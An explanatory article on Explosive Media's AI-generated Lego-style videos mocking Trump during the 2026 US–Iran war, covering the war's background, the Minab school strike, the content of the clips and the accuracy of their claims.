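# Explosive Media's AI-generated Lego-style videos mocking Trump during the 2026 Iran war

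## The war, the group and earlier Lego-style propaganda

Explosive Media is an Iranian group that makes propaganda videos with generative AI. In March 2026, a week after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, it began publishing short English-language animations in the style of the Lego films. The videos, many of them set to rap, mock US President Donald Trump and present Iran as the winner of the war. Lego had no part in the videos, which drew millions of views within weeks.

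Explosive Media assumes its viewers already know a good deal about the background. Its videos repeatedly refer to a bombed school, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the Epstein files. They appeared while the White House was publishing its own joke-filled videos about the war.

### The war up to the end of May 2026

- 28 February: The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The same morning a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city in the south. Iran began closing the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.
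- 7 April: The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire, with Pakistan as mediator. It was already 8 April in Iran, and some chronologies use that date.
- 11 and 12 April: Delegations met in Islamabad, with Vice President JD Vance at the head of the American side. They reached no agreement.
- 13 April: The US Navy began a blockade of ships going to and from Iran.
- 7 May: US forces struck military sites in southern Iran and Tehran, in response, Washington said, to Iranian action against American warships.
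- 19 May: Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, told a House committee that a ceasefire and a blockade were both in force. His exchange with one congressman is the subject of the Washington Examiner's *CENTCOM admiral calls Seth Moulton’s question about troops dying in Iran* (2026).

At the end of May, there was a truce but no settlement. The United States had extended the ceasefire indefinitely on its own initiative, the blockade continued, and most commercial ships still could not use the strait. Fighting resumed on 8 July.

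The strait, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, was Iran's strongest source of leverage because a large part of the world's oil and gas trade depends on it. Its closure sent fuel prices up sharply, and other countries, including China, ignored Trump's request for help in reopening it, according to The New Daily's *Iran and China troll Trump with mocking memes*. Although their country was under heavy bombardment and had lost its leader on the first day, Iranian propagandists could point to petrol prices in the United States as evidence that Iran was winning.

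### The Minab school strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") primary school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force charged with protecting Iran's Islamic system. The building had belonged to the base before it became a school more than a decade ago. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority. The fullest press account of the morning is the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). When staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early. Some parents were still on the way when the explosions came, and others had just arrived. Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. The agency could not establish how many struck the school itself.

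Two death tolls circulate, and both come from Iran. Iranian state media settled on 168 within days. Iranian officials gave a higher number, which The New York Times (2026) reported as at least 175 and Reuters (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026) as more than 175. American politicians later used the higher figure, writing in a letter of 13 July to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the strike "reportedly" killed "at least 175" people (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

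Itemized counts of the dead are lower than either figure. Al-Monitor (2026) published a breakdown from Iranian state media that totals 155: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver and one other adult. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, spent months examining open sources and identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It gives a range of 157 to 168. By that estimate, 168 is the maximum and 175 is too high, though no independent investigator had access to the site and the count may still change.

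Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys and girls in separate spaces, though people commonly call it a girls' school, and the itemised count lists more boys than girls among the dead. The figure of 168 includes adults, though retellings often treat them all as children. Iran's embassy in The Hague, for example, posted a tribute on 12 March to "168 innocent schoolchildren".

The evidence strongly suggests that the United States hit the school, but the US government has not accepted this. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a US military inquiry had made a preliminary finding that American forces struck the school with a Tomahawk cruise missile while attacking the base next door. No other country in the war uses Tomahawks. According to the inquiry, officers at Central Command had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The officials who described the finding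 to the newspaper stressed that it was preliminary and that nobody had yet explained why the data went unchecked. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued the next day that relying on old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Some later coverage, including The New Daily's, presented the finding as settled.

Over the summer, a US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the information never properly reached the people who develop targets. A former Pentagon official blamed Hegseth's cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who had worked in that office, said it had stopped updating the "no-strike" lists of schools, hospitals and mosques, and that colleagues already knew the lists were out of date.

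In May, Cooper told Congress that the school stood on an active cruise missile base and that this made the inquiry complex. Trump had said in March that Iran did it. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us," and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report.

In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran went further than the leaks. It found "reasonable grounds", a standard well short of proof in a criminal court, to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a second strike the same day at Lamerd, another southern city. The mission described the school as clearly identifiable, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). It also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity towards its own people. The Pentagon's findings were still secret in mid-October,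 when Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect nothing before the midterm elections of 3 November. According to the account relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the inquiry had been nearly finished for months.

The United States stayed silent, which left Tehran to tell the story. Iran had shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign reporters out, and families in Minab feared punishment if they spoke to outsiders. Iranian officials made the dead a national symbol. The football team arrived at the World Cup with "#168" pins on their jackets, and the delegation that negotiated with the United States named itself "Minab 168". Amnesty International, which had investigated the deaths in a March report, accused the authorities of exploiting the families' suffering for propaganda. The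 Lego-style clips draw on both the families' real grief and the state's use of it.

### Explosive Media

The group first called itself Akhbar Enfejari, Persian for "Explosive News". It opened accounts on Telegram and Instagram on 25 June 2025, according to *Explosive Media*, an investigation by Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) Canada, the foreign ministry unit that tracks foreign information operations. At first it posted one-minute vertical videos in Persian, in which human presenters talked about that month's twelve-day war between Iran and Israel. Few people watched them. On 7 March 2026 the group switched to English and to the AI-generated Lego-style videos that made it famous, and audiences in the West responded at once. It then added accounts on TikTok, Rumble, Threads, Bluesky and several other services, but kept posting Persian material on Telegram, some of it still with human presenters.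 The group says it is independent, but RRM Canada judges it likely to be linked to a senior figure in the Iranian state.

### The Epstein files

The first Lego-style clip shows Trump with a folder of papers on Jeffrey Epstein, and the subject recurs in the later ones. Epstein was an American financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to sex offences involving a minor. He died in a New York jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex-trafficking charges. The "Epstein files" are the US government's investigative records on him. In November 2025 Congress passed a law ordering the Justice Department to publish them, and Trump signed it after resisting the idea for months. The department released the largest batch, about three million pages, on 30 January 2026, four weeks before the war began, so the subject was already central to American politics when the Iranian animators took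 it up.

Trump's name appears many times in the files. The public record shows that he and Epstein knew each other socially in the 1990s and early 2000s and that Trump flew on Epstein's private plane in the 1990s. The files also contain unproven accusations against Trump, including tips from the public to the FBI. A mention in an investigative file is weak evidence, because such files contain press cuttings, address books and rumours as well as testimony.

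The records released before the war do not establish that Trump took part in Epstein's crimes. No prosecutor had charged him with an offence connected to Epstein when the clips appeared. Trump denies any wrongdoing and says he broke off the friendship in the 2000s. The clips nevertheless present his guilt as fact.

### The White House's own war videos

The White House was using jokes and pop culture in its posts about the war before Explosive Media did. On 5 March (the post itself is dated 6 March), its X account published a montage titled "Justice the American Way", which combined war footage with clips from *Top Gun* and *Tropic Thunder* and characters including Walter White from *Breaking Bad*, Optimus Prime, Superman and Iron Man's Tony Stark. Other official posts spliced missile detonations with SpongeBob SquarePants or showed Iranian officials as bowling pins knocked down by a ball.

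Much of the rest came from video games. One post, since deleted, mixed footage of missile strikes on Iran with clips from the shooting game *Call of Duty*. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, posted the cheat code for unlimited ammunition in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* above footage of air strikes. These examples come from 404 Media (2026), a technology news site openly critical of the administration, but the posts themselves were public and official. Before the war, in October 2025, the Department of Homeland Security had used the hero of the game *Halo* in a post against immigrants.

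The first Lego-style clip appeared a day or two after the montage "Justice the American Way", so the Iranian animators may well have started work before the montage came out. By the time of the later clips, the animators had a whole series of American videos to respond to.

The two campaigns seem to have been aimed at different audiences. Kelsey Atherton, chief editor at the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank, told 404 Media that the White House videos work like in-jokes in a group chat, holding existing supporters together and affirming that the cause is good. Atherton placed the best of the Iranian material in an older tradition of propaganda meant to persuade the other side to quit. This is a critic's interpretation, not a finding from audience research, but it fits the choice of material, since almost anyone recognises a Lego figure, while a joke about cheat codes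 only works for viewers who know the game.

### Earlier uses of the Lego look

Countries at war have long appealed to the enemy's public. During the Second World War and the wars in Korea and Vietnam, America's opponents dropped leaflets and ran radio broadcasts to demoralize its soldiers. Some North Vietnamese leaflets addressed Black troops and dwelt on inequality at home. Little of this material reached the United States. Social media removed that limit, and AI tools made it cheap to produce polished animation while a story is still in the news.

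State propaganda had used Lego-like figures before either side in this war did. In 2020 Xinhua, China's state news agency, released "Once Upon a Virus", a short film with Lego-like figures that ridiculed the American response to the Covid pandemic. In the film, a masked terracotta warrior warns about the virus and a Statue of Liberty dismisses the warnings. Like the 2026 clips, it makes an American symbol look foolish in toy form and has an English script, but its makers animated it before generative video existed.

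Before Moldova's parliamentary election in 2025, Russian propagandists circulated pictures of invented Lego sets that depicted soldiers' funerals, according to 404 Media. Part of the pictures' effect depended on people believing that the sets might exist. Explosive Media's clips, by contrast, use the Lego look as a style, and viewers know they aren't Lego releases.

Iranian state outlets had used the style too, in clips from 2024 and from June 2025, the month of the twelve-day war. Explosive Media therefore adopted a format already familiar in Iran. In March 2026, Iranian accounts borrowed from Pixar as well as Lego. Iran's embassy in The Hague shared an imitation of *Inside Out* in which demons inside Trump's head urge him to lie to reporters about the Minab school. The video spread widely in China, where censors allowed it.

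## What the clips showed

Counts of Explosive Media's videos differ. Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026) reported more than a dozen by 10 April, while Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026) reported about ten Lego-style ones a month later. One likely reason is that other accounts reposted the videos without credit and imitators copied the look, so the maker of several well-known clips is uncertain. The clips that drew most of the press coverage still form a fairly clear sequence, from a wordless film about a bombed school to a song eight weeks later asking Americans for peace.

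### "Narrative of Victory", 7 March

The first clip came out on a Saturday, a week after the Minab school strike. It lasts about two minutes and has orchestral music but no dialogue, so it needed no translation. A Lego-style Trump looks through an album labelled "Epstein file", with Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Satan at his side. Adnkronos' *Iran, Tehran’s ‘Lego’ propaganda, video shows Trump and Netanyahu with the devil* (2026) describes Trump in tears at this point and Netanyahu consoling him. Trump then punches a large red button, and a missile flies through the clouds towards a classroom.

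Naharnet's *Iran deploys Lego-style animation in propaganda war with US, Israel* gives the fullest account of the school scene. Girls in pink headscarves listen to a smiling teacher, who writes "My homeland is my life" on the board. The screen goes dark, then shows a pink backpack and pink shoes lying in rubble. An Iranian officer picks up the backpack and weeps, then becomes enraged.

The rest of the film shows his revenge. According to The Daily Beast's *Iran Trolls Trump’s Epstein Files Woes in Lego Propaganda Video* (2026), Iranian strikes land in Cyprus, Turkey, Dubai and Tel Aviv, armed speedboats race towards tankers in the Persian Gulf, and stockbrokers and Saudi businessmen weep over the price of oil. GB News identified the target in Cyprus as RAF Akrotiri, a British air base, in a caption reproduced by The New Daily. Coffins draped in American flags come out of US aircraft. At the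 end, the officer looks out at a burning American aircraft carrier, with the backpack in the dirt beside him. A closing text dedicates the film to pupils "martyred at the hands of Zionist and American terrorists".

The clip has no words, so its argument depends on the order of the scenes. Trump opens the file before he presses the button, so the war looks like an attempt to bury the file. The classroom comes right after he presses it, so the school looks like his target. On the day the clip came out, Trump told a reporter that Iran itself had hit the school. The animators had probably finished by then, but audiences encountered his denial and the toy classroom within days of each other.

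Sources disagree about who made this clip. RRM Canada attributes it to Explosive Media, and labels the copy on GB News's TikTok account accordingly. Naharnet and Adnkronos credit Revayat-e Fath, a state-run institute. The Daily Beast reports that Iranian state media broadcast the clip on Tuesday 10 March.

The credit to the institute is plausible. Iranian state media had already put Trump, Netanyahu and Satan together in a Lego-style video in 2025, and the 7 March clip has none of the English rap that became Explosive Media's signature. The group's real debut may have been a different early clip, in which Trump wakes in a cold sweat while Iran attacks American warships. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, traced that clip to the group's Telegram account. State television may instead have aired a film it had not made. RRM Canada's case about the group rests mostly on one of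 its presenters, so it is weak evidence of who animated the 7 March clip.

### The "Ceasefire Request" clip

In another two-minute film, the same three characters, Trump, Netanyahu and the devil, sit at a table and write a "Ceasefire Request". They send it to the Iranian high command, who rip it in half. Trump starts to cry, and a bruise appears on his right hand. Fortune (2026) explained in a survey of the jokes that bruising on the back of the real Trump's right hand had prompted speculation about his health. The New World's *Bricks and Slaughter* describes the film's scenes and takes its still from the group's X account, so the attribution to Explosive Media is fairly safe.

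Iranian, Russian and Chinese hackers then attack the United States. An Iranian figure writes "In memory of the victims of Epstein" on the side of a missile, more missiles hit Israeli and American targets, and the flag-draped coffins go home. In the last scene Trump climbs on to a stage made of those coffins and holds up a sign reading "VICTORY!" The camera then shows the back of the sign, which reads "I am a loser". His trousers are on fire, a reference to the playground rhyme "liar, liar, pants on fire".

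The film came out after the White House montage of 5 March. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, mentioned the sign and the "flaming backside" in a report published just after the ceasefire of 7 April. The plot suggests that the film came out before the ceasefire, because it shows Iran's generals scorning a truce, and Iran accepted one in April.

### The "L.O.S.E.R." rap, March

By 28 March the group had released the rap that many viewers know it for. RTÉ's *Slopaganda* describes the opening, in which Trump stands in the middle of a chessboard, wearing a king's crown and surrounded by soldiers. One lyric is "Send them to the slaughter, you're the only one to blame." Netanyahu thumps his fists, Trump starts to sweat, and the letters of the title word rise from smoking ash.

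Elsewhere in the video, Trump faces questions about the Epstein files and gets lost in a maze laid out like the Iranian flag. His slogan "Make America Great Again" becomes "Make Israel Great Again", or MIGA. Small Wars Journal, an American publication on irregular warfare, lists heavy US casualties among the video's themes. RTÉ describes toy coffins under the US flag as typical of the clips in general.

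One line is ambiguous. As Netanyahu thumps his fists, the rapper sneers at someone for "bleeding for your puppet" while shaking in a suite. The puppet is Netanyahu if the rapper is still addressing Trump, but it is Trump if the rapper is now addressing Netanyahu. The second reading fits the MIGA slogan and the clips that followed in April.

The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Pro-Iran groups have used AI to troll Trump* reports a similar couplet. An Iranian commander raps to Trump, "You thought you ran the globe, sitting on your throne," and promises to turn American bases to stone, as Trump falls into a bullseye made of Epstein files. Because the lyric mentions a throne, the scene may come from the same video as the crowned figure on the chessboard, but the newspaper doesn't give the video's title.

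The rap responded to a general mood in the United States rather than to a single event. 404 Media covered it as the group's latest release and reported it alongside rising petrol prices, a falling stock market, long airport queues and a Pew poll in which 61 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the war. The crown also had a meaning for Americans, because "No Kings" is the slogan of the mass protests against Trump that began in 2025. "Loser" is one of Trump's own favourite insults. The New World thought the people behind the "Ceasefire Request" film were good at spotting what would annoy him most, and the rap shows the same skill.

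The soldiers, by contrast, get sympathy as pieces on somebody else's board, and the lyric blames the man in the crown for their deaths. The later clips also distinguish Americans from their leaders, and this distinction eventually becomes their main theme.

### "One Vengeance for All", 29 March

A month into the war, the group widened its subject beyond Iran's grievances to include those of other victims of American policy. "One Vengeance for All" opens with a Native American chief and then shows other victims. Missiles then take off with dedications to Native Americans, to the detainees whom American soldiers abused at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and to the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655. Statues of Trump and Netanyahu collapse at the end.

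Sima Aghazadeh, who researches Middle Eastern culture and politics at the National University of Singapore, seems to describe the same video in *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*, published by the university's Middle East Institute. Trump fidgets in a war room while missiles marked "For Hiroshima" and "For Flight 655" fly towards their targets, to an AI-generated diss track. The USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Few Americans remember the flight, but in Iran it is a standard grievance against the United States. The clip puts it alongside Hiroshima, which viewers already know.

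RT, the Russian state broadcaster, shared a video that closely resembles this one but may not be the same one. 404 Media describes people who stare at the sky, one after another: an American Indian, a boy in Hiroshima, a schoolgirl in Minab and a little girl in front of the temple-like building on Epstein's island. The last is Qasem Soleimani, who commanded the Quds Force, the Revolutionary Guard's arm for operations abroad, until the United States killed him in January 2020.

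The two videos are probably the same work or two versions of it, but nobody has shown this. Both open with the same figure and include Hiroshima and a procession of victims, and people looking upwards would lead naturally into a shot of missiles. But 404 Media mentions no dedications or statues, describes a different ending, and does not credit the video to Explosive Media, though the same article names the group as the maker of the "L.O.S.E.R." rap. RT may have posted a shorter cut of "One Vengeance for All", or 404 Media may have described only part of it.

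The girl on Epstein's island stands for the victims of a private criminal, while the others in the procession died, or stand for people who died, in wars and killings by the American state. By including her, the animators present Epstein's crimes as another thing that America did to the world. Kelsey Atherton, the think-tank editor who spoke to 404 Media, called this link between the Minab victims and Epstein a "striking throughline" of the Iranian videos.

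Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, responded to the RT video on X. She wrote that its ideology was "resentment-driven, civilization-skeptical" and obsessed with cathartic violence by the "historically downtrodden". She added the phrase "wretched of the earth", the English title of Frantz Fanon's 1961 book on colonialism and violence. Rogers was placing the video in a tradition of anti-colonial thought that she dislikes, and did not dispute that Hiroshima or Minab had happened.

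404 Media answered that Rogers's description "felt like projection". Its article pointed to the Trump administration's own resentment, its destruction of institutions and its talk of revenge on behalf of the "forgotten man", and added that Iran had not started the war. This charge of hypocrisy doesn't refute her description, because the clip is about revenge, as its title indicates.

Aghazadeh objects that the clips present retaliation as "ethical bookkeeping" while leaving out the Islamic Republic's own victims, among them Iranians whom the state tortured and killed and the passengers of Ukrainian Flight 752, which Iranian forces shot down in 2020. The video that dedicates a missile to another airliner does not mention Flight 752.

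### The ceasefire clip, 7 and 8 April

In the days before the ceasefire, Trump threatened to bomb Iran back into the "Stone Age" and warned that "a whole civilization" would die. On the evening of 7 April, he announced the ceasefire instead. Explosive Media was already finishing a video, according to Ars Technica, and released it soon after the announcement.

One clip shows Trump huddling with the leaders of Gulf states and throwing a chair at American generals. Iranian commanders press a red button labelled "Back to the Stone Age", Trump's own threat, and destruction spreads across the Middle East to dramatic music. In the first clip, Trump had the red button. The Standard quoted the caption on X as saying, in part, "Trump surrendered. IRAN WON" and "TACO will always remain TACO."

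TACO stands for "Trump always chickens out". Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist, coined the term in May 2025 as a joke about the stock market. Several times, Trump had announced steep tariffs and share prices had fallen, then recovered after he delayed or cut the tariffs. Investors could make money by buying during the fall and waiting for him to retreat, a strategy that became known as the TACO trade. When a reporter asked Trump about the term later that month, he called the question nasty and said he was negotiating. His opponents soon used the word for any threat he did not carry out.

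The taco insult suited the animators because an American had invented it, Trump was known to hate it, and a taco is simple to draw. iChongqing's *How Iran Turned Social Media into a Battlefield Against Trump* describes one of the most widely shared clips after the truce, in which Trump sits on the ground in tears before a white flag and eats a taco. Combs (2026), in *Toy company treads gingerly on Lego-style pro-Iran videos*, credits Explosive Media with a video in which Trump has a terrifying dream about the results of bombing Iran's civilian infrastructure, with extreme suffering in the United States and throughout the Middle East. That video also ends with him tearfully eating a taco.

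These descriptions fit together if the destruction that follows the red button is Trump's nightmare and the taco is what he does on waking. This is a reconstruction, because no single account has both the button and the taco. If it is right, the video is a story about a man who imagines the consequences of his threat and changes his mind, rather than a fantasy of Iran devastating the region. That story is close to how Iranian officials wanted the world to understand the truce.

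"Surrendered" is too strong a word for what happened. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that both governments declared victory after the ceasefire. A threat followed by an agreement may have been a bluff or pressure that worked, and the acronym fits only a bluff.

### Israel and the blockade, April

Israel became a central subject of the clips in April. In one video from the week of the ceasefire, Netanyahu walks Trump like a dog, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site. The site also quotes a chorus addressed to American soldiers, which calls their rulers paedophiles and says they "ordered you to die for Israel". Small Wars Journal describes a longer video about Israeli control of the American government that ends with Trump planting an Israeli flag on the Capitol dome. These descriptions may refer to one, two or three videos.

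Lawrence Cline, a retired US Army intelligence officer writing in the journal, thought the animators were following an American argument. Israel's influence had been a theme from the start, but it became much more prominent once Americans were debating it. The Greek newspaper To Vima said the clips aimed to separate Trump from his supporters by portraying him as putting Israel before America and starting the war to distract people from Epstein. The March clips had mostly portrayed Trump as wicked and weak, and the April clips added the charge that he worked for someone else.

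To Vima describes a Lego-style version of *Pirates of the Caribbean* about the American blockade, with Trump as a buccaneer. In the clip, American forces struggle to open the Strait of Hormuz and blockade Iran's ports, and their ships sink. In reality, the blockade continued. The newspaper does not say who made the clip. The article is largely about Explosive Media, and borrowing from Hollywood fits the group's style, but several other Iranian accounts were making Lego-style videos by then.

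Another clip, of uncertain origin, refers to the video campaign itself. Trump sweats while "No Kings" protesters gather outside the White House and oil prices surge. Then an aide brings worse news: "Sir, the Iranians have released another animated video." Trump collapses in despair. iChongqing, a Chinese outlet, attributes the Lego videos in general to pro-government accounts but does not say who made this one or when.

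### The appeal to ordinary Americans, 30 April and 2 May

The tone changed at the end of April, after three weeks of truce. On 30 April the American news outlet Drop Site News noted that the latest Lego-style song had "less mockery of Trump and Hegseth" and spoke directly to ordinary Americans. The song refers to 1953, when the CIA helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddegh, Iran's elected prime minister. It describes what sanctions have done to Iranians and compares working people in the two countries, presenting both as "victims of a ruling class".

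Another song followed on Saturday 2 May. Common Dreams (2026) printed much of the lyric and attributed the video to the team behind many of the viral Lego clips, without naming Explosive Media. The video shows daily life in Iran and the United States during the war, with Iranians queueing for food and bombs falling on their cities. The singer tells listeners, "It's not you, America. It's the ones who lead you," and the chorus runs, "From Tehran to DC, we're screaming for peace." The song portrays American politicians as greedy puppets who profit from selling weapons. The singer's friends are workers who struggle to pay for food and students who march in protest.

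Trita Parsi, executive vice president of the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, saw this as deliberate. He wrote on the day of release that the team was "doubling down on building bridges" between the two peoples while treating the American government and "system" as the enemy. He believed the music, lyrics and images were all meant for disillusioned Americans. Common Dreams called the 30 April song a pivot away from ridicule, and Parsi's phrase "doubling down" suggests that the second song confirmed the change.

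The April clips had already shown ordinary Americans sympathetically, as protesters or as people afraid of being sent to fight. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Combs about a video in which an Iranian talks over Zoom to people in Portland and San Francisco. The two songs kept that sympathy but dropped most of the jokes. The larger change was that they also dropped the theme of revenge. Five weeks after "One Vengeance for All", the singer wants everyone to put down their guns and stop firing missiles.

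Iran's situation had also changed. During the bombing, boasting about its missiles was clearly useful at home and abroad. By May, Iran was under a truce and a naval blockade, and it stood to gain if Americans grew tired of both. A song for peace suited that position, but two songs in three days are weak evidence of a lasting strategy.

The lyric is also one-sided, which the tune makes easy to miss. "The leaders" in the chorus could include Iran's, but the verses accuse only American ones. The singer praises American students for marching against an unjust system. Iranian government forces had killed thousands of people during protests in Iran earlier that year, according to a UN estimate cited by RTÉ, but the song does not mention them.

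### The cast

Trump is always recognisable by his hair, and he is usually sweating. The Standard described the character as old, isolated and "prone to childish tantrums". He cries when a letter comes back torn, throws furniture when he is angry and has bad dreams. He is dangerous only at the start, when he presses the button. After that he is a frightened child in a position of power, and the joke is the contrast with the strongman image he promotes.

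In the early clips, Netanyahu is Trump's companion, sitting beside him and, in one account, comforting him. By April he is holding the leash. To Vima also mentions clips in which he is a puppet master pulling America's strings, though according to Small Wars Journal, some of the puppet videos probably came from other makers. Netanyahu is also shown drinking blood.

Satan plays a smaller part, sitting with the two men while they read the Epstein file and again while they write their request for a truce. He seems to be there mainly to show whose side they are on. Iranian leaders have called the United States the "Great Satan" since the revolution of 1979. The clips turn the slogan into a character, so even viewers who have never heard it can understand the point. Atherton objected that this makes the ordinary hawkishness of two politicians look like supernatural evil.

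Epstein himself hardly appears. His name appears instead, on a folder, a missile or a target, where it gives Trump a motive for the war and marks the American side as depraved. A spokesman for the group who calls himself Mr Explosive described the second purpose when the BBC asked why the files came up so often. He said the files show audiences what kind of confrontation they are watching, with Iran "seeking truth and freedom" against people "who associate themselves with cannibals". The interview was reposted as Marketing Magazine's *We Spoke To The Man Making Viral Lego-Style AI Videos For Iran*. The reference to cannibals comes from an online theory about the Epstein files.

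The clips show Hegseth as a vomiting drunk with crusader tattoos. He really does have a Jerusalem cross tattooed on his chest and "Deus vult" ("God wills it"), a rallying cry of the First Crusade, on his arm. Muslim viewers need no explanation of either. The drinking refers to his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025, when Democrats pressed him about reports of heavy drinking and an allegation of sexual assault. He denied the allegations, and prosecutors had brought no charges. One April video is largely about these allegations and accusations of adultery.

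The Iranian figures are much less individual. They are officers and commanders who grieve, resolve to act and fire, and they never look ridiculous. This is the most conventional part of the clips as propaganda, since only the enemy is portrayed inventively. The clips turn America's leaders into cartoon characters, and 404 Media recalled a remark that the cleric Shahab Moradi made on Iranian television after Soleimani's death in 2020. Moradi said Iran could not take revenge in kind because America's only heroes were cartoon characters such as Spider-Man and SpongeBob.

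### Green, red and the story of Husayn

Some of the imagery means more to Shia viewers than to the Americans the lyrics address. Green and red dominate many of the clips. The group told Al Jazeera that green stands for Husayn ibn Ali's fight for justice and red for the oppressor. In 680 Husayn, a grandson of the Prophet Muhammad, refused allegiance to the caliph Yazid, whose much larger army killed him and most of his companions at Karbala, in what is now Iraq. Shia Muslims mourn him every year, and in the traditional Iranian passion plays about the battle, his side wears green and his killers wear red.

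Husayn appears as a character in several of the group's videos, according to the BBC interview, and Mr Explosive, the group's spokesman, kept a green-feathered helmet associated with Husayn on the desk during the call. He sat in red and green light, which the BBC and The Jerusalem Post read as the colours of the Iranian flag. The Karbala story uses the same two colours, so an Iranian designer can refer to the flag and the story at once, although red is one of Iran's own colours on the flag and the enemy's colour in the story.

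Karbala also helps explain why a series about winning keeps returning to dead children. In the Shia telling, Husayn was right even though he lost the battle, and his death obliges later generations to stand up to tyrants. The first clip tells a similar story, in which innocent people die and a mourner takes up arms. For decades Iranian propaganda told the Karbala story solemnly. Narges Bajoghli, who studies Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, told To Vima that Iran's leaders had realised their messaging was not working, and the newspaper noted that the old martyrdom imagery had been poorly received in the West. Explosive Media kept some of that imagery but surrounded it with rap and toy bricks, so an American viewer could enjoy the taco joke without noticing the helmet.

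## Which claims in the clips were true, and the charge of antisemitism

The clips are obviously animated, but they make claims about real events, and at least one American commentator repeated those claims as news. In its April interview, the BBC asked Mr Explosive, the group's spokesman, about several of the inaccuracies.

### The captured airman

On Friday 3 April, Iran shot down an F-15E, a two-seat American fighter-bomber. In one of the group's clips, Iranian forces capture a downed airman. Al Jazeera's *‘Vengeance for all’* reproduces a still of Lego-style Iranians chasing him after bringing down his plane.

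The shootdown was real, and for two days the capture could easily have happened too. American forces picked up the pilot within hours, but the second crew member, a weapons systems officer with the call sign "Bravo", landed miles away and hid in a mountain crevice. Kim, Lee and Magdy (2026) reported in *A CIA deception campaign in Iran helped the spy agency* that a presenter on a channel affiliated with Iranian state television promised a reward to anyone who handed over an "enemy pilot". Meanwhile, the CIA spread a false story inside Iran that the Americans had already found him and were moving him out by road.

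US special forces reached him about 50 hours after the crash. Axios' *Second crew member from F-15 downed in Iran rescued by U.S. forces* (2026) and a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline date the rescue to 4 April. Altman and Newdick's *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO* (2026) dates it to Easter Sunday, 5 April. The two dates are compatible because Iran shot the plane down early on Friday morning, and 50 hours later it was early Sunday in Iran but still Saturday evening in Washington.

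There was little public evidence of the rescue at first. The US government had released no photographs by 6 April, and in *These photos of F-15 airmen being rescued from Iran aren't real*, Briceño (2026) found that the rescue pictures circulating online were AI-generated. People who doubted the US account could therefore point to fake images that supported it.

Much better evidence came in September, when Bravo described the episode on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which also showed declassified Pentagon video of rescuers making their way towards him. His parachute was damaged, and the fall broke his back, an arm and a shoulder, but he climbed a 7,000-foot ridge. Egypt Independent's *Airman shot down in Iran shares harrowing rescue story* (2026), a republished CNN report, adds that Hegseth and his political appointees had pressed both airmen to appear, according to CNN's sources, and that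 the pilot declined. The Pentagon's chief spokesman called this "a complete lie". Even if CNN is right, such pressure is a reason to watch for embellishment, but it hardly suggests that Iran was holding Bravo.

Iran's own statements also count against the clip. A captured American colonel would have been a great prize, and Iran had advertised a reward for him. Yet its military said only that it had foiled the operation, which it called "a deception and escape mission", according to Al Arabiya's *Iran says US airman rescue may have been cover* (2026). The statement did not mention a prisoner.

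### The uranium story

When the BBC challenged Mr Explosive about the capture, he said, "Possibly there was no lost pilot, there was no rescue operation," and claimed that the Americans' main goal was to steal uranium. The BBC cited US officials who said the airman was receiving treatment in Kuwait. He replied that only 13 percent of what Trump says is based on facts. His suggestion that there was no lost pilot contradicts his own group's film, which shows Iran capturing the airman.

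The theory was already circulating. On 6 April Esmaeil Baqaei, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, said the possibility of a "deception operation to steal enriched uranium" should not be ignored. His reason was that the airman was supposedly in Kohgiluyeh and Boyer-Ahmad, a south-western province, while the American planes had landed far away in central Iran.

Some people outside the Iranian government had similar doubts. TRT World's *Rescue mission or attempt to seize uranium* reported that analysts and former officers wondered why so many troops and aircraft were in Isfahan province, home to most of Iran's highly enriched uranium. One of them, Arash Reisinezhad of Tufts University's Fletcher School, thought the operations south of the city of Isfahan had nothing to do with a rescue. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, pointed to a 29 March Wall Street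 Journal report on a proposed operation to seize the uranium. That plan also involved landing cargo planes in the Iranian desert.

The American account explains most of this. According to CBS reporting that Altman and Newdick summarise, Bravo was hiding in mountains south of Isfahan, and planners chose a strip of farmland 10 miles from him over another site 17 miles away. Two transport planes were to bring in small helicopters in pieces, which would then fly seven minutes to his ridge. The planes got stuck in wet, sandy ground, other aircraft came to fetch the stranded troops, and the Americans blew up what they left behind. At least half of Iran's uranium stockpile is thought to be in a facility nearby, and on this account the force landed near it because the airman was hiding in the same area.

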